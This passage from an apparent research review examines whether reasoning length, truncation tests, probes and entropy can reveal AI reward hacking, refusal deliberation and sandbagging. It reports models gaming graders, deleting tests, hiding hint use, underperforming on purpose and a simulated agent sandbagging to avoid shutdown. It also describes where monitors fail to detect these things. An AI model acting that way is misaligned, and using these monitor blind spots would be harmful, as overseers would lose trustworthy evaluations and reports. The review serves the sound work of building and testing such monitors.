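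Practice during a single experiment doesn't seem to remove the delay in people. In *When deception becomes easy*, people who lied on most trials were still slower to lie than to tell the truth, even after the researchers controlled for the extra time it takes to switch between the two. But training changes a model far more than a single experiment changes a person, so it might still remove the delay in models.

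### Reasoning that leaves something out

Unfaithful chains of thought mislead by omission. The finding mentioned earlier, that they run longer, comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). Young (2026) summarises its results in *Lie to Me*. Chen's team added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

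The extra length may come from suppressing the truth, but there are simpler explanations. A model that doesn't mention the professor has to argue for C some other way, which takes more words than writing "the professor says C." Hard questions could also produce the pattern, if they lengthen the reasoning and make a model more likely to use a hint without saying so.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and found no consistent relationship between reasoning length and faithfulness. GPT-OSS-120B had one of the shortest median lengths (951 tokens) and the second-highest rate of acknowledging hints, but OLMo-3.1-32B was nearly as faithful with a median of 3,290 tokens. Young compared whole models with each other, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. A monitor would use length to distinguish one model's unfaithful answers from its own faithful ones, and the evidence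 on whether the unfaithful ones are longer still comes from two models released in early 2025.

Long reasoning can also lead a model to invent reasons for an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes questions that a model declined to answer for lack of information when it had a smaller reasoning budget. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, it reasoned for longer and made up grounds for answering yes or no. The extra length came from the larger budget, and the model wasn't hiding a truth it knew.

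## Does longer reasoning show that a model is weighing a forbidden request?

Experiments on open-weight models suggest that a model has usually settled on refusing or complying with a forbidden request, such as one for help with identity theft, before it starts reasoning. This limits what a monitor can learn from the token count. Weighing a request in the chain of thought might take more tokens, but longer reasoning can be a sign of weighing only if the outcome is still open when the reasoning begins.

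### Before the reasoning starts

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts written to get past a model's safety training, and 2,885 benign prompts that sound harmful enough for models to refuse them by mistake. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labeled it as one.

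The researchers trained a probe to predict this outcome from the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning, using an enlarged set of 6,750 benign prompts. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models, or from 0.90 to 0.97 with harmful and benign prompts pooled. A classifier given only the first token itself did little better than chance, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60, so the probe was detecting the model's processing of the prompt. Similar probes placed along the prompt did poorly until the last few positions, where their scores rose sharply.

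A probe can predict a model's answer accurately even if the model hasn't already decided. Some requests are clear-cut, and a probe that recognised them would score well even if the model reached its answer by reasoning each time. To find out whether the reasoning affects the answer, researchers have to interfere with the reasoning.

### A measure of indecision

Ri and colleagues had each model write eight chains of thought per prompt. They cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of those answers that are refusals, then

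continuation variance = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

This measure is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, its maximum, when half the answers are refusals. It is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19 when 5% are refusals, and 0 when all the answers agree. With only eight answers per cut, it averages 0.875 even when each answer has a 50% chance of being a refusal, because small samples often split unevenly by chance.

In all four models, the average was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning, and it kept falling. An average of 0.2 could mean that nearly every cut left about a 6% chance of the less likely outcome, or that 23% of the cuts left even odds and the rest were settled. So the result shows that indecision is uncommon after the first fifth, but the model may still be undecided on a minority of requests.

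Continuation variance measures indecision better than length does because it depends on what the model might still do. Suppose a model writes 1,500 tokens planning a careful answer to an alarming but legitimate chemistry question, and it answers every time, so its continuation variance is 0. On another request it writes 150 tokens, and after the first 30 it is equally likely to refuse or comply, so its continuation variance at that point is 1. A monitor that relied on length would wrongly identify the chemistry question as the request the model was undecided about.

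However, the measure would miss a model that deliberates at length but reliably reaches the same conclusion, because its continuation variance would be low throughout. The measure is also impractical for routine monitoring. Each prompt requires 320 sampled answers, and the tester must be able to restart the model from the middle of its reasoning, which customers of the big providers can't do.

In a related experiment on thinking budgets, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning and made it answer immediately. If they did the same here, a low variance means that the model's answer *at that point* was predictable, but further reasoning could still have changed it.

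In another test, they ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and compared the more common outcome in each set. Reasoning changed that outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set, but it didn't make the models better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. With reasoning, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds of prompt, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

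### Changes of mind that change nothing

Chains of thought about risky requests often read like deliberation, with a legal concern followed by a conclusion that the user is probably a researcher, and then by new doubts. Ri and colleagues checked whether these changes of direction matter. They took 500 prompts, sampled four chains of thought for each, and used three leading language models to label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one change of direction.

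For each change, the researchers cut the chain just before and just after it and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. In about 74% of cases the outcome was already fixed, meaning that at least 95% of the answers sampled before the change fell on the same side. Between 71% and 92% of the changes, depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. The rest nearly always moved the rate in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation occurs, but rarely.

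The amount of visible wavering is also a poor guide to how much of it is real. Qwen3-8B changed direction 1.20 times per chain on average and GPT-OSS-20B only 0.32 times, but the number of changes that affected the outcome was almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.09 per chain. Wavering takes tokens, so a monitor that counted tokens would pick up Qwen's many inconsequential changes of direction along with any real indecision.

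### When the reasoning does decide

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave four open-weight models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and five final answers from each chain. Another model scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Scores for answers from the same chain would agree if the reasoning determined the outcome, but would vary as much as scores across all five chains if the prompt alone determined it.

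The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop is a statistical artefact, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25. If a model complied with a request 10% of the time whatever it had written in its reasoning, the average standard deviation would still fall from about 0.28 to 0.17. Qwen3-8B's fell by the same proportion, so its row is weak evidence. GPT-OSS-20B's drop is far too large to explain this way.

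The clearest evidence comes from comparing chains of thought for the same prompt. When someone asked GPT-OSS-20B for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned, two of its five chains of thought consistently led to compliance and the other three to refusal. Since the request was the same each time, the difference must have arisen in the reasoning.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point where the outcome became fixed. They picked prompts like this one, where the result was close to 50/50 overall but almost certain once the chain of thought was known. After each sentence of the reasoning, they had the model write the rest ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of outcomes collapsed early, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole chain.

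Small differences in the first sentence of its reasoning could determine whether the DeepSeek model complied or refused. On a request about identity theft, it nearly always complied if the first sentence described the model as trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime. It refused all 15 times if the sentence described someone as asking how to commit it. The two openings are about the same length.

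Ri and colleagues tested a defence with a similar effect, which starts every chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first." With it, Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but its refusals of benign prompts rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The model refused more but deliberated less, with changes of mind that affected the outcome falling from 0.19 to 0.03 per chain.

The two studies are mostly compatible. Both tested GPT-OSS-20B, whose scores in the table above vary little even across different chains of thought (0.045, where a coin toss between full compliance and refusal would give 0.5). For most prompts, then, the outcome hardly depends on which chain the model writes, which fits the finding that a probe can predict the outcome from the first token. The coin-toss prompts are a minority that Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected, and the average continuation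 variance can be low even if a few prompts vary widely. The early collapse in the DeepSeek model also fits, since the opening sentence usually falls within the first fifth of the reasoning.

GPT-OSS-20B's gradual narrowing is harder to reconcile with the claim that little changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. The choice of prompts may explain it, or the method may, because Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model keep reasoning after each cut. Running both methods on the same prompts would settle this. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that reasoning sometimes determines whether a model refuses, but that on most requests the outcome is predictable before the model has done much reasoning.

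### Predicting an unsafe answer partway through

If early reasoning already indicates the outcome, a monitor might catch an unsafe answer before the model finishes reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this on five open-weight models whose developers had trained them on mathematical and scientific reasoning without further safety training. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from there, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of each sentence to predict whether the answer would be safe.

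The reported F1 scores combine how many of the safe answers a detector finds with how often its predictions of a safe answer are correct. With the full chain of thought from one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69 out of 100, compared with about 52 for the best monitors that read the text and 27 for random guessing. Text monitors performed poorly because in many chains the model acknowledged that a request was illegal and then gave a harmful answer anyway.

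Chan and colleagues also asked seven computer science graduate students to make the same predictions. Those who first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who saw none. Interviews afterwards suggested that the students who had studied the examples relied on superficial features, including the length of the chain of thought. The study was small, with seven students and 60 test cases, but it is a direct warning about using length as a sign of unsafe answers, since these students seem to have found a pattern in length that didn't hold.

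The probe's F1 score rose steadily with the share of the reasoning it was given, from about 50 at the start to between 75 and 80 at the end. The researchers estimate that reliable prediction takes about half of the chain. That is later than the results of Ri and colleagues suggest, but F1 and AUROC aren't comparable, and the outcome may be less determined at the start in models with weaker safety training.

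Some models seem likely to refuse until just before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate how likely a model was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In models with poor safety training, the probe's score rose, stayed high, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. These models refused more often when the researchers cut their reasoning short and made them answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop in the score.

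The high plateau may reflect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary answers from everyday chat. But another experiment indicates that something suppresses refusals near the end of the reasoning. The researchers found that some attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, pushed the probe's score down. Switching off 3% of the heads cut the share of harmful prompts that succeeded to below 10%. The score drops within the few stock tokens that close the reasoning, so the token count would not reveal it.

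### More thinking, different choices

Effort settings can also be used to test whether the amount of reasoning affects what a model does. On forbidden requests, the effect has no consistent direction. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests in *SafeRBench*. Among the Qwen3 models, turning reasoning on made the answers riskier in the smallest and largest versions and safer in the mid-sized ones. Ri and colleagues found that larger thinking budgets raised compliance in most of their models but made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. Forcing a model to keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped changed little.

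The most detailed results on recent models concern a different kind of choice. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtectionBench, a set of 285 short dilemmas. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. The dog is in no danger, but the e-book reader is about to be ruined. Four human raters always chose the object. The table shows how often each model put the person or animal first at its lowest and highest effort settings.

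| Model | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.9% | 5.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.8% | 27.5% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32.0% | 18.1% |

With more thinking, seven of the eight models moved towards the object, but unevenly. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's change came between no reasoning and low effort, where its rate fell to 6.4%. MiniMax M3's rate rose slightly to 46.3% at low effort, then fell sharply at the top setting, while Claude Sonnet 5's barely changed.

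The direction can even reverse within one model. For eight scenes that often led models to choose the person or animal, Li and colleagues first asked about the risk to each side separately. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B always judged correctly that the object was in more danger, yet it still put the person or animal first in 57.8% of conversations. With reasoning off, the figure was 22.6% of the conversations in which it had judged the risks correctly. Cutting its reasoning off after 64 tokens also reduced such choices on these scenes, from 65.6% to 28.1%. (Researchers use similar cuts to look for shortcuts in a model's work.)

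The content of the reasoning affected the model's choice more than its length did. The researchers inserted one of three sentences into the same unfinished reasoning and let Qwen3.5-27B continue. The sentences had the same number of tokens, so a token count taken right after the insertion would be identical in all three cases. The model put the person or animal first 57.3% of the time after a neutral sentence, 52.2% after a reminder of the physical facts, and 85.7% after a sentence stating that people or animals come before property.

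None of these dilemmas involves a forbidden request, and dealing with the dog first breaks no rule. But they show that a link between reasoning length and choices found in one model or set of questions may disappear or reverse in another.

### Do refused requests get longer reasoning?

A monitor would ideally have typical reasoning lengths for requests that a model refuses, requests that it answers, and borderline ones. The closest comparison is in *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 early reasoning models on harmful requests and jailbreaks. Unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, but the paper counted the whole response, including the final answer. Since a refusal can take one sentence and a harmful answer may contain pages of instructions, the totals could differ even if the reasoning was equally long.

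Jiang and colleagues also made the DeepSeek-R1 models skip their reasoning, keep it very short, or continue it for up to 10,000 tokens. All three changes made the answers safer than the default, and skipping the reasoning helped most. If both less and more reasoning than usual make a model safer, no single threshold on length will separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' design would allow a better comparison. When the same request leads to refusal after some chains of thought and compliance after others, a researcher could count the reasoning tokens in each group. Because the request is identical, its difficulty and wording couldn't explain a difference in length. Measuring continuation variance on the same chains would show whether the longer chains were the ones that left the outcome undecided.

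Any pattern found this way might be specific to one model's training. Two of the safety training methods that Ri and colleagues tested would probably change the length of reasoning in opposite directions, so long reasoning about a forbidden request would mean something different in each resulting model. R1-ACT trains a model on examples where the reasoning identifies a harmful request as harmful and then ends, which teaches the model to refuse after little reasoning. RAPO rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request, so the most dangerous requests should get the most analysis.

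## Can too little reasoning reveal cheating?

A loophole is easier than the task, so a model that cheats should need less reasoning than an honest one. For example, if the answer to a hard problem is in the prompt, the model can copy it with almost no work. A monitor would then look for too little reasoning instead of too much. Counting tokens won't show how little reasoning the model needed, because it may still write a lot.

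In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small model that had to work out how many carrots a horse could earn by hopping around a chessboard. The expected answer, 0, appeared before the question as if it were a problem number. In its chain of thought, the model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, discussed whether the route was possible, and then concluded that the most the horse could earn was 0, an answer the calculation can't have produced.

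### Forcing an early answer

Wang and colleagues call their method Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, or TRACE (an unrelated benchmark of coding trajectories has the same name). It measures how much of the chain of thought the model needed:

1. Let the model write its full chain of thought.
2. Cut the chain at fixed fractions of its length.
3. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
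4. Score the forced answers with the reward used in training, loophole included, and average them. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per cut. In programming, they took one answer and used the share of tests it passed.
5. Plot average reward against the fraction of the chain and take the area under the curve.
6. Flag the response if the area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

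With cuts at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and *R* as the average reward at each cut, the area is

(*R*₀/2 + *R*₂₅ + *R*₅₀ + *R*₇₅ + *R*₁₀₀/2) / 4

Here are two invented responses that both end with full reward:

| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a hint | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |

The first model could have earned most of its reward without writing anything. For example, if the untrained model averages 0.4, TRACE flags the first response and passes the second.

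TRACE requires much more access than counting tokens does. The tester must be able to restart the model partway through its reasoning, as with continuation variance, and must also have a way to score the answers.

### Planted loopholes

To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model, on problems with loopholes of their own making:

| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grading |
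|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears where a problem number would | Any negative number passes |
| Programming | The solution appears, with an instruction not to use it | Any program containing "else" passes |

They also trained matching models without loopholes. A model counted as a cheating model once it earned more reward than its honest counterpart.

The researchers labeled single responses using counterfactual tests. For a loophole in the prompt, they swapped the correct hint for a wrong one, and if the model then failed, its original answer counted as cheating. For a loophole in the grading, they rescored the same answer with a sound grader. These labels are more reliable than labels for whether a model suspects it is being tested, because they are based on what the model does when the loophole changes. They aren't perfect, since a wrong hint might mislead a model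 that could have solved the problem unaided.

When every mathematics problem in a 3-billion-parameter model's training included the hint, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 on the model's responses, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the chain of thought. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the chain of thought scored below 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 in mathematics when only about a quarter of the training problems included the hint, and when only half had the flawed grading.

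F1 is harder to interpret than AUROC because it depends on how common cheating is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of cheats flagged. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of cheats in the sample. If half the responses are cheats, its F1 score is 0.67, even though it can't distinguish cheats from other responses. An F1 score of 0.6 is better than flagging everything only if fewer than 43% of the responses are cheats. The mathematics result is therefore much stronger evidence than the programming result.

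The mathematics comparison was also easier than it looks. The honest group included responses to problems without a hint, so a detector could score well by recognising when the prompt revealed the answer. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving cheating and honest models the same prompts, including the loophole. TRACE still beat the text monitors by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in programming.

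The text monitors did especially badly when the grader accepted negative numbers. Some models solved the problem normally, got 22, and answered −22. Their reasoning looked sound because the cheat was only the minus sign at the end. TRACE caught these models because the answers they were forced to give were negative wherever their reasoning was cut off. Counting negative answers would have caught them too, but TRACE has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know which oddity to count.

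#### Length gave no warning

The number of tokens in the chain of thought didn't distinguish the cheating models from the honest ones. It changed in much the same way in both during training, while the TRACE score rose sharply in the cheating model and stayed flat in the honest one. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared single responses and also found no clear difference between cheating and honest answers in the number of characters, words or sentences, for either kind of loophole it studied.

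This fits how the models were trained. Training rewarded the answer and did not penalize length, so it did not encourage a model that had found the hint to stop writing.

The one exception was the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which stopped writing a chain of thought when any program containing "else" passed. Wang and colleagues left it out of that comparison because TRACE had no reasoning to cut. Counting tokens would have been enough to flag this model.

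### What later tests found

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested TRACE on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Their visible hint said that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. Their hidden hints and flawed graders resembled the original ones. They also built a faster version of TRACE that makes the model start its answer at each cut and measures the entropy of the first token. This entropy is low if the model has already settled on an answer, right or wrong. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the three models.

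| | TRACE, mathematics | Entropy version, mathematics | TRACE, programming | Entropy version, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible hint | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Hidden hint | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Flawed grading | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The mathematics results largely hold up, but the programming results are weak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that programming answers are longer, which makes it harder to tell when the model has settled on one.

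Cheating was hardest to detect when the hint was visible, probably because a model forced to answer before reasoning has little choice but to use an obvious hint. An honest model that would otherwise have worked the problem out may then appear to be cheating. A hint disguised as a problem number doesn't have this effect on a model that never learned to use it.

Asking the model how confident it was worked badly. In one model, the stated probability that an answer would pass the grader was usually lower when the model was cheating. For programming with a visible hint, the AUROC was 0.135, so flagging low confidence instead would have scored 0.865, higher than both methods in the table. With flawed grading, the AUROC was 0.572, meaning confidence tended to be slightly higher when the model was cheating. Someone would therefore have to know the kind of loophole before deciding whether to flag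 high or low confidence.

The gradient study, which shares an author with the original TRACE paper, found larger weaknesses. TRACE reached an F1 of about 0.6 in programming and on multiple-choice logic questions. In mathematics it reached at most 0.53 during early training, when cheating was still spreading and a warning would have been most useful. The study's own method computes the change in the network's parameters that would make each response more likely, then sorts responses into two groups by the direction of that change. Someone inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group is the cheating one. This method scored about 0.8 in programming and logic, but it needs full access to the network.

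#### Doing without a grader

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, avoided the need to score answers by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. They recorded the point in the reasoning at which at least four out of five matched. On 50 school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model typically reached that point 3% of the way through when the prompt stated the answer, and 73% of the way through when it didn't. The AUROC was 0.878, or 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model got right both times.

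The labels record only whether the prompt contained the answer, so a model that ignored the hint and solved the problem itself would still count as a cheating case. The study therefore shows that the method detects when an answer is available early, but not that it can determine whether the model relied on that answer.

### Where the method breaks down

Every test so far used small models and short reasoning. Wang and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in mathematics and 600 in programming, while a current reasoning model may write tens of thousands. The loopholes they planted were also simple, and they expect real ones to be subtler.

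Real agents sometimes take shortcuts without admitting it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Running in their native agent software, GPT-5.4 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71.1%. Across 681 cheating runs, the agent named the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59.3%. In many of the others, a monitor reading the agent's text would have had little direct evidence of cheating. But these agents run experiments over many steps, and it is harder to force an early answer from an agent halfway through training a classifier than from a model doing algebra.

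Loopholes that take effort to exploit are a problem for TRACE but not for text monitors. The researchers disguised the hint as a calculation, so that 12 became 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn to exploit it but eventually did. A text monitor caught the more complicated versions well, because the model had to write out the calculation. The two methods complement each other, with TRACE most useful for loopholes so easy to exploit that the model's text shows no sign of them.

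Easy tasks cause false alarms. If a model can solve a problem without written reasoning, its answer is already correct when forced at 0% of the chain of thought, and the curve looks like that of a model that cheats. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem because the model can guess. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on such questions, or on puzzles about who is telling the truth, relied less on their chains of thought.

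Overthinking can also raise the score of an honest response. If the model in the worked example doubled the length of its honest chain by rechecking everything after it reached its answer, the rewards at the five cuts would become 0, 0.2, 1, 1 and 1, and the area would rise from 0.275 to 0.675 without any cheating. Reasoning models recheck a lot, so this is a serious limitation. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the inflation on clean problems and adjusting the threshold, but they haven't tried it.

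The threshold is also reliable only if the model was honest before training. If the starting model already uses hints in prompts, the threshold is too high and TRACE misses later cheating. A small set of problems known to be free of loopholes would give a safer threshold.

TRACE also misses cheating that fails. If a model tries a shortcut that doesn't work, its forced answers earn little reward at any point, so the area stays small.

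Finally, the repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In the retest, TRACE took about 4 seconds per response, compared with about 0.3 for the entropy version. Shen and colleagues cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and sampled five answers at each cut, so a 300-token chain needs about 50 extra answers and a 20,000-token chain would need more than 3,000. They recommend the method for audits and suggest probing a few early points first.

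Wang and colleagues also present TRACE as a way to discover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and the model identified the hint in the problem number. But their prompt had already told the model that cheating cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The result shows that the scores sort the responses well, but it is poor evidence that TRACE would reveal a loophole nobody had thought of.

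### Effort inside the network

Researchers can also measure real effort by how many layers a language model uses before its prediction of each token settles. The model passes data through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction of the next token after each one. The prediction settles early for an easy word such as "and", but it may keep changing until nearly the last layer for the result of a calculation.

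Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned this into a measure. For each token, they compared the probabilities at every layer with those at the final layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. They call a token deep-thinking if it settles in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

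The researchers tested eight model settings on four sets of hard mathematics and science questions. The ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.687, while token count's was −0.594. Both correlations look stronger than they would for single answers, because the researchers sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages. Still, the contrast shows again that more text doesn't necessarily mean more useful work.

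The two measures can diverge widely. On one problem in the paper, a wrong answer took 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%, while a correct one took 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong answer still contained more deep-thinking tokens, about 3,900 compared with about 700, because the ratio measures how concentrated the effort was rather than the total amount. The ratio also fell when the researchers raised the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, probably because the extra tokens were easier ones. A monitor would need the effort setting to interpret the ratio, just as it would to interpret raw length.

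Chen and colleagues didn't study cheating, but Wang and colleagues suggest the measure as a possible alternative to TRACE. A small reason for optimism is that, in one response, the answer "13" settled at earlier layers after it had appeared once in the text. An answer that the model copies from the prompt might also settle early, and researchers could test this on the models with planted hints. Like a probe, the measure needs access to the network's internals.

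### Watching the cheat as it happens

Someone with access to a model's internals can also look for cheating directly, without measuring effort. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations that Qwen3-8B produces while it writes code. They collected 173,561 trajectories in which the model had up to three attempts at a programming problem. Another model judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a rewritten test or a hard-coded answer.

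The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.997 when they were combined with simple features of the finished files and compared attempts at the same problem. They caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate and added about 8 milliseconds. The classifiers that use only activations can run before the model has finished, and the best of them reached an AUROC of 0.949 three quarters of the way through the final attempt.

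The most useful finding for other detectors is that HackTrace classifiers recognised attempts to cheat far better when their training labels counted failed attempts as cheating. If a model deletes one failing test but another still fails, labels that count only successful cheats mark the attempt as honest. On problems where the model could edit the tests, classifiers trained with such labels scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts. Classifiers trained with labels that counted all attempts scored between 0.96 and 1.00.

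HackTrace is far more accurate than TRACE, but the cheating it looked for was easier to detect. A deleted test is visible in the files, whereas a copied answer to a mathematics problem looks exactly like an honest one. A classifier that used only simple features of the files already scored 0.985. The cheating was also prompted, since the model's instructions were to pass the tests "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and, when the tests were read-only, allowed it to recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. With an earlier version of the instructions, which stated only that the tests were read-only, the model did not cheat in any of 160 runs. Nearly all the detection results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so it is still unknown how well the classifiers would work on a current agent.

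### Can effort expose deliberate underperformance?

A model that sandbags, or fails a test on purpose, also hides how it reached its answer. Sandbagging can take more or less effort than answering normally, so a monitor can't look only for too little. The model does extra work if it finds the right answer in order to avoid it, but almost none if it picks an answer without reading the question.

Clinicians who suspect a patient of faking memory loss use multiple-choice questions. Someone who truly doesn't know the answers will score at about chance, so a score well below chance means the person knows them and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer right. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead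 of avoiding the correct answer, so small models seem to use the method that takes less effort.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1% when told to do badly. If correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, this policy scores at about chance, so the clinical test can't tell the model from an honest guesser. The lopsided choices are a clue, which a tester can confirm by shuffling the options to see whether the model keeps choosing the same positions. But the paper concedes that a capable model could spread its wrong answers as an ignorant one would.

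Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out what a perfectly rational sandbagger would do. Their simulated agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability and picks one of five actions each time. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 points on average and the safest scores 2.4. The agent wants points, but if its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down and it loses what it has collected. If it stays below the limit, they release it for *N* further steps without supervision. The value of a strategy is therefore

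expected payoff during the tests + chance of passing × *N* × 78.4

With a limit of 100 points and *N* = 100, passing is worth 7,840 points, so the agent will give up nearly everything during the tests to pass them.

To detect this, Dyer and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable a sequence of scores would be for the rational sandbagger and for an incapable agent that always picks the safest action. They simulated 10,000 sequences for each agent. The test was almost perfect with a limit of 500 points, however long the agent expected to be free afterwards, but almost useless with a limit of 100 and *N* = 100.

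A lenient limit gives the sandbagger room for a few dangerous answers, which an incapable agent would rarely produce. Under a strict limit, the sandbagger has to play safe nearly every time and becomes indistinguishable from the incapable agent. The strictest limit, 100 points, was hard for even a truly incapable agent to stay under. By the paper's probabilities, an agent that always chose the safest action would reach it by accident slightly more than half the time. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the tests are. They also point out that a clever agent could anticipate their test and sandbag another way. The test also works only if the evaluators can specify how a sandbagger and an incapable model would each behave.

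All three tests measure answers or scores, not reasoning. Forcing the model to answer early might also help. If it gives the right answer when cut off early but a wrong one after more reasoning, it may have abandoned the right answer on purpose. Ordinary mistakes can produce the same pattern, so the tester would need to compare how often it occurs with the rate for a model known to be trying.

Even this would fail on a model that never reasons about underperforming, because its decision to underperform would use no reasoning tokens. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to do worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify them among harmless models. The first team built the underperformance directly into the networks because future systems may not need a chain of thought to decide when to underperform.

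## Does uncertainty in a model's word choices reveal anything more?

Two responses of the same length can differ in how sure the model was of each word. Token entropy measures this, so it might reveal hesitation that a token count misses. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on lie detection, where token probabilities usually did worse than asking the model whether its answer was true.

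### Three kinds of uncertainty

If *p* stands for the probability of each possible next token, the entropy is the sum over all of them

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

in units called nats. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.33, and if one token is certain, it is 0. Researchers usually average the entropy over a whole response. Some instead average the probability of the tokens that the software actually drew, which tends to be high when entropy is low. In the two examples, that average would be 0.50 and 0.82.

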